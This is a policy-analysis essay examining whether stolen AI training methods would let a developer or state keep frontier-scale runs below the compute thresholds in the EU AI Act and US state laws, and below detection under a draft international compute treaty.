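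Know-how about training data may be the easiest to rediscover. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, cited in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), has pointed out that many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could find by training small models on different mixtures and comparing the results. Lawyers expect something similar in other industries. One quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* wondered how long it would be before AI could work out how to replicate Coca-Cola from the ingredients on the can. If AI systems speed up this kind of search, secrets that can be tested with little compute will lose their value sooner than those that need a large cluster to confirm.

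A thief who keeps a training run just below a legal threshold to avoid notice would lose little of the benefit of compute-dependent techniques. These techniques give less in small runs than in large ones, but a run that size is small only compared with the very largest. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* places the main benefits of mixture-of-experts above 10²³ FLOP. The EU's threshold is a hundred times higher, so a run at half that threshold would still be far above 10²³ FLOP.

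### What a thief still has to supply

A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen recipe. The engineers are probably the hardest of these to judge from outside, because much of what they know is never written down. A recipe may include the learning rate that worked but leave out the warning signs that a run is about to fail, or not distinguish the settings that matter from those left over from an earlier project. People who try to reproduce published work regularly run into this problem, and their difficulties are the best available evidence of what a thief would face.

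Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, and a colleague trained small models using public recipes and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. When they trained their version of GPT-3 on the Pile, a large public dataset, the gradients spiked and training became unstable, even though OpenAI had described the model at length in 2020. The recipe for a later model, GPT-NeoX, did worse than GPT-2's at the largest size, which may be due to noise in the test or imperfect settings. They mainly tuned the peak learning rate, and expect the uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars indicate.

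A small team with a limited budget is a poor stand-in for a national laboratory, but the team concluded from its experience that much model research has served to keep very large runs from breaking down, as when gradients explode or memory runs out, and has saved comparatively little arithmetic. In its tests, the model recipes of 2025 were 3.7 times as efficient as those of 2019, while the data of 2025 was 12 times as efficient. A stolen recipe's compute multiplier therefore understates its value, because the recipe also lets the thief finish the run.

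Experts can get opposite results from the same method. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD, an old and simple optimiser, when each batch held more than 128 examples. Other researchers have since reported that SGD comes close to the newer Adam with the right settings. The optimiser Muon was a similar case before Moonshot corrected it.

Some methods also depend on particular chips. FlashAttention computes attention in pieces that fit in a graphics chip's small, fast memory, which avoids slow transfers from its larger memory. In the Chicago experiments it cut the bigger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes. A rival whose chips had a different memory layout would have to rework it and might gain less from it. But FlashAttention saves only chip-hours, so a thief who could not adapt it would not need more FLOP. Techniques that lower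 the FLOP count, such as a better data mix or a better balance between data and model size, are mathematical choices, so they carry over to other hardware much more easily.

Interactions between techniques make a partial theft less useful, but seldom useless. Dwarkesh Podcast reports that gains from data and gains from model recipes were mostly independent. A developer could benefit from the newer data without the newer recipe, and adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlapped considerably. Multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give about 44, but the measured joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. A thief with an up-to-date model recipe and a poor dataset could therefore benefit from a stolen data pipeline alone, but by less than its separate multiplier suggests.

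Hiring a lab's researchers solves some of these problems better than stealing its files, because the researchers bring judgement that was never written down. There is little public evidence of what such hires achieve. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for years and had its files, and no known model resulted, but he may have lacked the other people, the money or the time.

### How quickly a stolen recipe goes out of date

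A technique can stay useful long after it becomes public. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both use byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens from 2015, and both use the transformer and AdamW, which date from 2017. DeepSeek also drew on a 2014 method for dividing work within a graphics chip. Stealing methods like these would save a rival nothing, because they are already public.

A rough calculation shows how much delay costs. Suppose that methods improve sixfold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, and that the rival would have stayed a fixed number of months behind the leader without the theft. If the rival steals the leader's whole recipe once, the saving left when it begins its own run is

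multiplier = 6 ^ ((lead − delay) ÷ 12)

with the lead and the delay in months. With a lead of seven months, the multiplier is 2.8 on the day of the theft. If the rival spends three months adapting the code and testing it, the multiplier has dropped to 1.8 by the time training starts. With a four-month lead, the same delay reduces it from 1.8 to 1.2, which is hardly worth a spy's trouble.

The calculation probably understates how long the advantage from theft lasts. It treats progress as smooth, but a technique that only large experiments can confirm may stay out of a rival's reach for much longer than the average lag. It also assumes that the stolen recipe won't help the rival make further discoveries, which is unlikely. A spy who stays in place or a hacker who keeps access can also send updates, which would limit the rival's delay to the time it needs to put each one into practice.

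An international limit on computing could keep training methods secret for longer. Gundlach and colleagues argue that such limits would make compute-dependent techniques harder to discover as well as to use. Barnett doubts that caps alone would slow progress dramatically, but accepts that they might do so by 2028 if they held researchers to about 10²⁴ FLOP or 1,000 H100s. Under an agreement that strict, a rival that obeyed the limits on its experiments would have trouble rediscovering a large-scale method, so a stolen copy would be valuable for years.

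## Would the smaller run fall below legal reporting thresholds?

Laws that now use compute thresholds require developers whose models exceed them to inform the authorities or the public and to assess the models' dangers, but they don't limit how much computing anyone can use. A developer who uses a stolen method to stay below a threshold avoids most of those duties. Given the leads in training efficiency measured so far, this would work only for runs already fairly close to a threshold.

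### The thresholds in December 2026

In the EU, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The July 2026 amendments left this threshold unchanged, according to the European Commission's online text of the rule, *Article 51*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which can be before training starts. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

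Three American states have set the line ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. California's law, enacted in September 2025, is already in force. According to *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, anyone who trains a model above that line must publish basic facts about it on release and report critical safety incidents to the state. A "large" developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

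New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and rewrote it in 2026, adopting California's approach to defining a frontier model and its $500 million revenue test (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Enforcement starts in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois followed in July 2026 with an act that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Of the three states' laws, only Illinois's requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), and that requirement starts a year after the act takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

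| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Role of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | None |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force | More than $500 million brings heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Enforcement from January 2027 | More than $500 million makes a developer "large" |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | More than $500 million brings heavier duties |

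The American threshold comes from an October 2023 executive order that required companies to notify the federal government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No company had officially reported a model above the general threshold by July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler. Two years later, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed the general threshold and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

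### What counts towards the total

Whether a training run falls below a FLOP threshold depends on which FLOP the law counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the Commission's interpretation, which doesn't bind the courts. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, it must also count the compute used to produce those weights. 8-bit operations count in full.

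California's statute counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It leaves much else open.

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | California's statute |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
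| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluating the model | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

Under the EU's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. Compute used in failed data-generation experiments doesn't count if the developer discards the results. The guidelines don't mention full-size training runs that fail. By the same logic, the compute for a failed run would be excluded if the developer discarded the weights and started over, but would count if training resumed from a saved copy.

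The guidelines exclude compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. A thief skips this research, but that doesn't lower his legal total, because the total never included it. A company that spent 10²⁶ FLOP discovering a technique and a rival that copied it would report the same figure for the same final run. The technique helps either company stay under the threshold only by reducing the compute that the run itself needs.

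Distillation gets similar treatment. The compute used to train the teacher model doesn't count, even if the teacher belongs to someone else. The compute used to generate its answers does count if the answers aren't public, which on a plain reading includes answers collected from a rival's commercial service. The developer couldn't know how much compute the rival's model had used to generate them, but the amount would probably be small. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per active weight for each token, a third of the training figure. If the model that generated the 160 billion tokens in Anthropic's accusation had a trillion active weights, which is a guess, it would have used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to generate them, or 3% of the EU threshold.

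New York's original act went further, treating a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million, National Law Review reports. DeepSeek-V3's final run cost $5.6 million at the usual assumed price for renting chips, so the rule could have covered models of that size if their developers had distilled them. It was an unusual attempt to cover a low-cost model because of where its abilities came from, but it applied only to models trained on another model's answers, not to those built with a stolen optimiser or data pipeline. The 2026 rewrite removed the rule, according to Cooley.

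Heim and Koessler recommend measuring pretraining compute alone, because the known scaling laws describe pretraining and because a developer may fine-tune the same model many times, and each time would require a new calculation. They also considered fine-tuning compute small. Apart from one small robotics model, the most they knew of was about 14% of pretraining compute. That was in 2024, before developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. Under a pretraining-only rule today, a company with a stolen post-training recipe could pretrain a smaller model, do more of the work in reinforcement learning and report only the pretraining compute. The EU and Californian totals include both stages.

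One gap remains because, under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could use up to 10²⁵ FLOP to further train an open-weight model that originally took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without becoming responsible for the result. A good post-training recipe could change a model's abilities considerably with much less compute. The original developer would still have duties for the original model, but would have no part in the modification. The Commission accepts that few modifications now reach the one-third threshold and calls the rule forward-looking.

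### Reaching a model below the line

In the EU, training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that it poses systemic risk. The legal test is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stolen methods would meet that test if it performed as well as those models, and the Act would classify it as a systemic risk from that moment. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts, using criteria such as the model's size, data and number of users.

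However, the developer of such a model doesn't have to come forward. Under the guidelines, until the Commission adopts further tests, a developer must notify it only when a model crosses the compute threshold or results from a large modification of a model already classed as a systemic risk. Below the threshold, the Commission has to find the model itself. That shouldn't be hard if the model is on public sale and scores near the top of well-known benchmarks, so a stolen method would probably let its user avoid supervision only for some months. A developer who wanted to avoid attention could hold back the best version or publish few scores, at some commercial cost.

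Lighter duties begin at 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose. The developer must then keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, which the authorities can request. Stolen methods could not plausibly bring a frontier run below that level. But the Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk, and several of the companies closest behind the American leaders publish their models' weights. Their licences don't qualify if they restrict commercial use or charge large users. If the licences do qualify, a run under 10²⁵ FLOP requires only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, neither of which covers the model's dangers.

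The American laws have no such fallback. Revenue above $500 million adds duties only for a company that has trained a model over the computing threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions.

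### A run the size of Grok 4's

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest figure it had published for any model by September 2025. To produce an equally capable model with less than 10²⁶, a developer would need a compute multiplier of 5. To get under 10²⁵ it would need 50. Turning round the formula that converts a lead into a multiplier gives the lead that a thief would have to steal:

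lead in months = 12 × log(multiplier) ÷ log(yearly rate)

| Threshold | Multiplier needed | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 20 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (California, New York, Illinois) | 5 | 18 months | 11 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 10²⁵ (EU) | 50 | 43 months | 26 months | 16 months | 11 months |

The measured leads are four to seven months. At 6 times a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, a complete theft would shrink the run to between 1.8 × 10²⁶ and 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still over the American threshold. At Epoch AI's guess of 10 times a year, a seven-month lead would shrink it to 1.3 × 10²⁶. At 20 or 60 times a year, a seven-month lead would bring the run under the American threshold, but those rates include what followers gain from training on stronger models' outputs. No rate in the table brings the run under the EU threshold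 with a lead of seven months or less, even before the deductions for published research and overlapping techniques.

The saving matters more for runs that start nearer a threshold. With multipliers of 1.8 to 3.8, a run that would otherwise have taken up to 1.8–3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below the US threshold, and one that would have taken up to 1.8–3.8 × 10²⁵ would fall below the EU threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, near the top of the EU range, and a developer with the most favourable multiplier could have matched it with 9.5 × 10²⁴. An honest estimate could also put a run that close on the wrong side of the threshold, since the EU guidelines let developers estimate their compute to within 30%. A developer who reported 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith could have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

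A fivefold gap between two companies is plausible, though. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the compute, which put it almost exactly at the American threshold. If most of that difference came from methods, a developer in xAI's position could have brought its run down to the threshold by stealing from a competitor whose model came out only a month later. The lead in months is an industry average and can badly understate what one company would gain from another.

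Even without theft, better training methods would eventually bring the smaller run below the thresholds. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 6 each year, a developer with the best methods could match Grok 4, released in July 2025, with under 10²⁶ FLOP by about June 2026 and under 10²⁵ by about September 2027. A follower four to seven months behind would reach each point that much later. Stealing all the methods would remove that delay, except for the time the follower needs to make them work. For any given level of ability, the law would therefore stop covering new models about half a year earlier with theft than without it.

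### Whom the thresholds bind

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market includes selling access over the internet and uploading the weights to a public repository. A company outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it does either. Crowell & Moring read the three state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

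A foreign state's laboratory that trains a model for its own government wouldn't report a run of 10²⁷ FLOP to the EU or California, so it doesn't need a method that cuts the run to 10²⁵ to avoid reporting. Stolen methods can weaken the reporting laws only when a company sells its models where those laws apply and would otherwise have had to report.

Even within that group, the laws depend on developers reporting honestly. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both the EU and the revoked American order relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and had no independent technical means of checking them. A company willing to lie about its compute can do so while using ordinary training methods. A stolen method is more useful to a company that wants its figures to hold up under investigation, because the smaller total would be true and the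 company would have no duty to report it.

The American penalties would do little to deter such a company in any case. New York has cut its maximum fines tenfold, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation. By Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate, renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million. A method that halved that cost would save about $35 million, many times the fine it avoided.

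### Is compute the right trigger?

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that crossing one should oblige a developer to notify the authorities and examine the model, and that the results should decide which safeguards the model needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires a risk assessment from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and with American environmental rules, under which a fuller assessment starts once a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. A first filter can catch too many models if some can be exempted later. In the EU, a developer can argue that its model crossed the threshold without having the abilities of the most advanced models, and drop the extra duties if the Commission agrees.

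Missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one, because nobody then examines the dangerous model. Stolen methods cause this kind of error. The EU can partly correct it by designating models that fall below the threshold, while the American states would have to amend their laws.

Heim and Koessler regard better methods as natural progress rather than circumvention. They accept that thresholds may have to fall as methods improve, but see reasons to keep them level or even raise them. Cheaper training would bring universities and small companies over a fixed threshold, and society may become better at coping with a given level of capability. They treat the pace of algorithmic progress as only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall.

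Lowering the threshold over time is a reasonable answer to gradual improvement in methods, and theft adds less to the problem than one might expect. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its threshold hasn't changed in the 28 months since. If methods improved 3-fold a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell 13-fold over that period. At 6-fold a year, it fell 65-fold. Given the leads companies hold today, a complete theft of methods would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 to 3.8. Heim and Koessler thought regulators should reconsider the American threshold at least every couple of months, and a regulator who came close to that would correct for more than a thief could gain. But a regulator who lowers a threshold has to judge the general state of the art, and can't tell from published research what one company has taken from another.

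Whether the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is now too high or too low depends on its purpose. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the most advanced models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold was at the lower edge of the frontier. A run like Grok 4's now uses 50 times that much computation. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold well below the frontier as a very cautious choice with a large margin of safety, and the EU now has that margin because it left the number unchanged while runs grew. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models of the day. If the aim is to identify those models, the threshold would still catch one trained with stolen methods, because the margin is several times larger than the computation those methods would save.

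If the threshold is meant to catch every model that could do a certain amount of harm, it already misses some. California's law defines catastrophic risk by fixed amounts of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that could contribute to such harm is equally dangerous whether its training took 10²⁶ operations or a tenth as many.

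In 2024, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a sound proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she overlooked the thresholds' limited role as a first filter and misdescribed existing laws. They largely conceded her premise, calling compute a very crude proxy because it is only loosely related to a model's training error, which is loosely related to its abilities, which are in turn loosely related to its dangers.

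Events have partly supported Hooker's objection. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, but its training compute was well below the EU's presumption threshold, while Llama's was more than three times that threshold. The saving came mainly from a published design, so it required no theft. A threshold that separates two similarly capable models released in the same year is a poor guide to danger for models near it, and a stolen method would matter mainly for those models. Her objection is weaker for models far above the threshold, because there is no published example of a developer matching the best models of the day with a fiftieth of their compute.

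The most direct fix would be to set the legal thresholds in effective compute, so that a better method would raise the reported total instead of reducing the developer's duties. Heim and Koessler advise against this for now. Besides the disagreement over which test to use, a developer couldn't know the figure before training, and outsiders might need access to the developer's secrets to verify it. Publishing the figure could also reveal how far a company's methods had advanced. Someone using stolen methods would have a strong reason to understate how good they were, and a regulator would find that claim harder to check than a count of chips and hours.

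## Would inspectors and intelligence services still notice the run?

A regulator can count chips and hours only at a site it knows about. The reporting laws rely on developers to report their own runs, and they don't cover a state laboratory that trains models for its own government. To monitor such a laboratory, other governments need spies or a treaty that lets inspectors in, and either way someone has to find the chips. Stolen methods reduce the number of chips a run needs, but a very large site can shrink considerably and still be impossible to miss.

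### From FLOP to chips and megawatts

For a run of known length, the formula that turns FLOP into chip-hours also gives the size of the cluster. Suppose an Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, averages 40% of it and works for 90 days. Suppose also that each chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. One chip then performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

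A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, would need about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts (MW) of power. If better methods cut the FLOP tenfold, the same model would need about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW.

The leads measured so far suggest that a complete theft would cut the computing needed by a factor of only about 1.8 to 3.8. A factor of ten would need a lead of about 15 months if methods improve 6-fold a year. The table gives the cluster needed for three sizes of run, the largest being Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

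| Run with ordinary methods | No saving | Multiplier of 1.8 | Multiplier of 3.8 | Multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 161,000 chips, 225 MW | 89,000 chips, 125 MW | 42,000 chips, 59 MW | 16,000 chips, 23 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 18,000 chips, 25 MW | 8,500 chips, 12 MW | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 1,800 chips, 2.5 MW | 850 chips, 1.2 MW | 320 chips, 0.5 MW |

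These numbers depend on the quality of the engineering as well as on the FLOP. An average utilisation of 40% is above the 15–35% that Denain and Wu consider normal for pretraining. Within their range, the 10²⁶ run would need between 37,000 and 86,000 chips. It would need only about 13,000 under the assumption in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI. That assumption is 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, described there as realistic but optimistic. The difference between mediocre and excellent engineering therefore changes the chip count more than stealing a typical lead in training methods could.

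For comparison, Scher and colleagues count sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents among the very largest of late 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100 chip, so the unit also covers other makes of chip. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, such a site draws at least 140 MW. The ordinary 10²⁶ run would take up about a third of such a site, and the run with a tenfold saving about 3%. Companies have kept building since then, so both shares would be smaller at the largest sites now.

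According to Ansari, the revoked 2023 US executive order made companies that rent out computing report any cluster that had very fast networking and ran faster than 10²⁰ operations a second, the speed of 100,000 H100s. Even a run using ordinary methods on a 32,000-chip cluster would have fallen below that threshold, so the government would have learned of it only from the developer.

### What gives a cluster away

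There are few published estimates of how small a cluster must be to escape outside detection. Scher and colleagues give some in the notes to their treaty. They think sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their footprint and power draw, and because the press reports on many of them. They think intelligence services could probably also find sites of around 10,000. They consider it unclear whether sites of 1,000 could be found, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They cite no study for these estimates, and they had some reason to be optimistic because their proposal works only if detection does. But they concede that small clusters would be hard to find, even though this counts against their proposal.

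After a complete theft, a run like Grok 4's would still need at least 42,000 chips, so it would be easy to notice. The cluster needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would shrink from one that intelligence services could very probably find to one of close to 10,000 chips. A 10²⁵ FLOP run needs only about 3,200 chips even without theft, and stolen methods could reduce that to a size that Scher and colleagues are no longer sure would be detected. Theft would therefore make the most difference to the detection of runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which are much smaller than today's largest.

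Each kind of evidence weakens differently as the cluster gets smaller. Satellites photograph buildings and cooling plant, and Ansari points out that infrared images can show the heat of an undeclared data centre. But a picture of a roof doesn't show how many chips are under it. Epoch AI's estimate of the cluster behind GPT-4.5 drew on satellite images, and the top of its range was still more than twice the bottom.

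Electricity use is the closest thing to a direct measurement, because an inspector can convert energy into a rough number of FLOP. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. By the assumptions above, the ordinary 10²⁶ run would draw 300 times as much power, or 45 MW, and the run with a tenfold saving would draw 30 times as much, or 4.5 MW. But an inspector can't tell from a meter whether a computer is training AI or running climate simulations, molecular modelling or financial calculations, which also keep large computers busy around the clock. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. False alarms are presumably more common at lower power, because many more buildings draw 4.5 MW than 45 MW.

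Sales records can help trace the chips. At the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips for a 32,000-chip cluster cost around $1 billion, and those for a 3,200-chip cluster about $100 million. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so new ones are fairly easy to track, but older ones are harder. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for financial investigators, and that governments may refuse to open military data centres to outsiders. It helps that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. But Barnett focuses on the absolute number of untracked chips rather than their share of the total, because a state needs only enough for one dangerous run, and a stolen method reduces the number required.

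When a developer rents chips, the provider's billing records already include the type of chip, the hours and the network traffic. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training from such data with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The tests involved cooperative customers, and nobody has systematically tried the software on customers who wanted to mislead it. Each provider's records also cover only its own business, and they don't include chips that a developer owns.

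The last source of evidence is people. The draft treaty provides for protecting whistleblowers, and national authorities could interview technicians who know how to build data centres. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. This evidence doesn't shrink in proportion to the FLOP, because a run one quarter the size still needs engineers who can keep a long training run stable, and their colleagues, families and former employers could notice. A thief does need fewer researchers, since someone else has already found the new methods. Even so, stealing methods probably weakens evidence from informants less than it weakens the other kinds.

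### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed public proposal for limiting AI training by international agreement. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. No government has adopted it, and its drafters say the political will doesn't yet exist. They describe its numbers as guesses that need further study.

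| Limit | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10²⁴ FLOP | No run may exceed it |
| Post-training | 10²³ FLOP | No run may exceed it, including further training of models that existed before the treaty |
| Monitored training | 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need advance approval and inspection |
| Cluster size | 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must be in declared and monitored facilities |

The 10²⁴ cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the cap would allow, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded it by mid-2025. They set the cap below the level at which they expect danger "given current algorithms", partly as a buffer against better methods.

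The cluster limit supports the caps by making a forbidden run impractically slow. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who kept within the limit could still do small experiments freely. The limit also covers memory, at the equivalent of 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have fast links between them or work together on a task.

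For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to hand over all its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors in the building would both have to approve the run in writing. The coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

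That list would make a stolen method awkward to use openly. The code that inspectors read would include any unpublished optimiser or data pipeline, and if it wasn't on the list, they would have grounds to stop the run and ask where it came from. The main danger would therefore be runs on undeclared chips, which inspectors never see.

Inspections could also help people steal training methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, and they would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the facility. This rule protects a dataset or a large body of code, but it does much less to protect an insight that an expert inspector could remember and state in a sentence. A treaty meant to limit training could therefore spread the methods that make small runs more powerful.

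Each country would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. The drafters expect that governments could easily locate the largest sites within days or weeks. They consider it a significant challenge to prove that no country is running a secret project on undeclared chips, so they propose short-notice inspections and continued spying.

Much depends on these measures, judging by the treaty's own numbers. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, a size the drafters are unsure would be detected, could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, which is three times the cap and close to what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Its operators could break the treaty without stolen methods. Stolen methods with a multiplier of 1.8 to 3.8 would let them train a model that would otherwise have taken between 6 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

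### How better methods wear the limits down

*The Closing Window* takes this treaty as its model and examines what could make it unworkable. One factor is more efficient training, which Barnett says defeats the limits in two ways.

First, better training methods may let developers train a dangerous model under the cap, in a declared facility with inspectors watching. For example, if methods improve 6-fold a year, the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3, which Barnett doesn't class as dangerous, would fall below a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after about eight months. The coalition would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would bring more harmless work under inspection.

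Second, developers could train a dangerous model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Lowering the cap doesn't help, because no inspector is present to enforce it. The coalition would also have to lower the cluster limit and find the clusters, which the drafters say gets harder with every reduction. Barnett writes that, at the extreme, a single consumer graphics card would be enough to train such a model, and governing AI through computing would probably become infeasible.

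How soon that could happen depends on how fast training methods improve, which is disputed. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. Sixteen H100s complete about 5 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, or one two-thousandth of that. If methods improved 3-fold a year, they would close the gap in about seven years. At 6-fold it would take a little over four years, and at 60-fold, the highest rate Barnett quotes, just under two. These estimates are probably too short, because they assume that techniques work as well on sixteen chips as on thousands, and many of the best ones don't.

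A theft would bring the date forward for one country by roughly the length of the lead it stole, currently four to seven months. That is small compared with the years of ordinary progress. But the treaty would also restrict research into better methods, which should slow ordinary progress a great deal. It would not remove the secret methods companies already had when governments signed, and if the restrictions worked, those methods would become one of the main ways for a country to gain efficiency.

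Theft would also come without warning. Scher and colleagues worry less about steady progress, which they say would give plenty of warning that the limits were failing, than about sudden jumps. Their example is the transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the older rate. A theft would be a smaller jump, but the coalition might see even less of it. Researchers published the transformer for anyone to test, whereas a stolen method would let one rival do more with its chips without giving outsiders a reason to lower the limits.

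Distributed training could also make a large run harder to notice. Most large runs keep all their chips at one site. Distributed training divides the work among several smaller sites, so an observer looking for big buildings could miss a run that uses as much total FLOP as ever. Better training methods make such a run easier to miss because they reduce the total FLOP that the sites have to share.

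Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the limit on their size, having internet companies help spot suspicious traffic, and using ordinary intelligence work. He admits that a competent adversary might defeat the traffic checks and that lower limits mean more intrusive searches. AI companies and independent groups continue to publish research on distributed training, so a rival wouldn't have to steal these techniques. Barnett considers the spread of distributed training difficult to reverse, and the spread of more efficient methods almost impossible to reverse.

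His argument doesn't predict when the limits would fail, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, so he recommends acting early. A reader who thinks dangerous models will always need far more compute than today's models do could accept his reasoning and still conclude that the limits would hold for a long time.

### An analyst who counts chips

Without a treaty, an intelligence service has to estimate a rival's progress from outside, and would naturally start with the computing hardware it can see. Suppose an analyst finds a site with 10,000 H100s, drawing 14 MW. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, the site could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The analyst looks up what models trained with that much computing can do, assumes the rival's methods are typical of a follower, and reports the result.

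If the rival has stolen the leader's methods, the analyst's estimate is too low. With a multiplier of 1.8 to 3.8, the run's effective compute is between 5.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the formula for Ho and colleagues' capability scale, those multipliers are worth 0.10 to 0.22 points. Leading models gained 0.55 points a year, so the analyst would think the rival was roughly two to five months further behind than it was.

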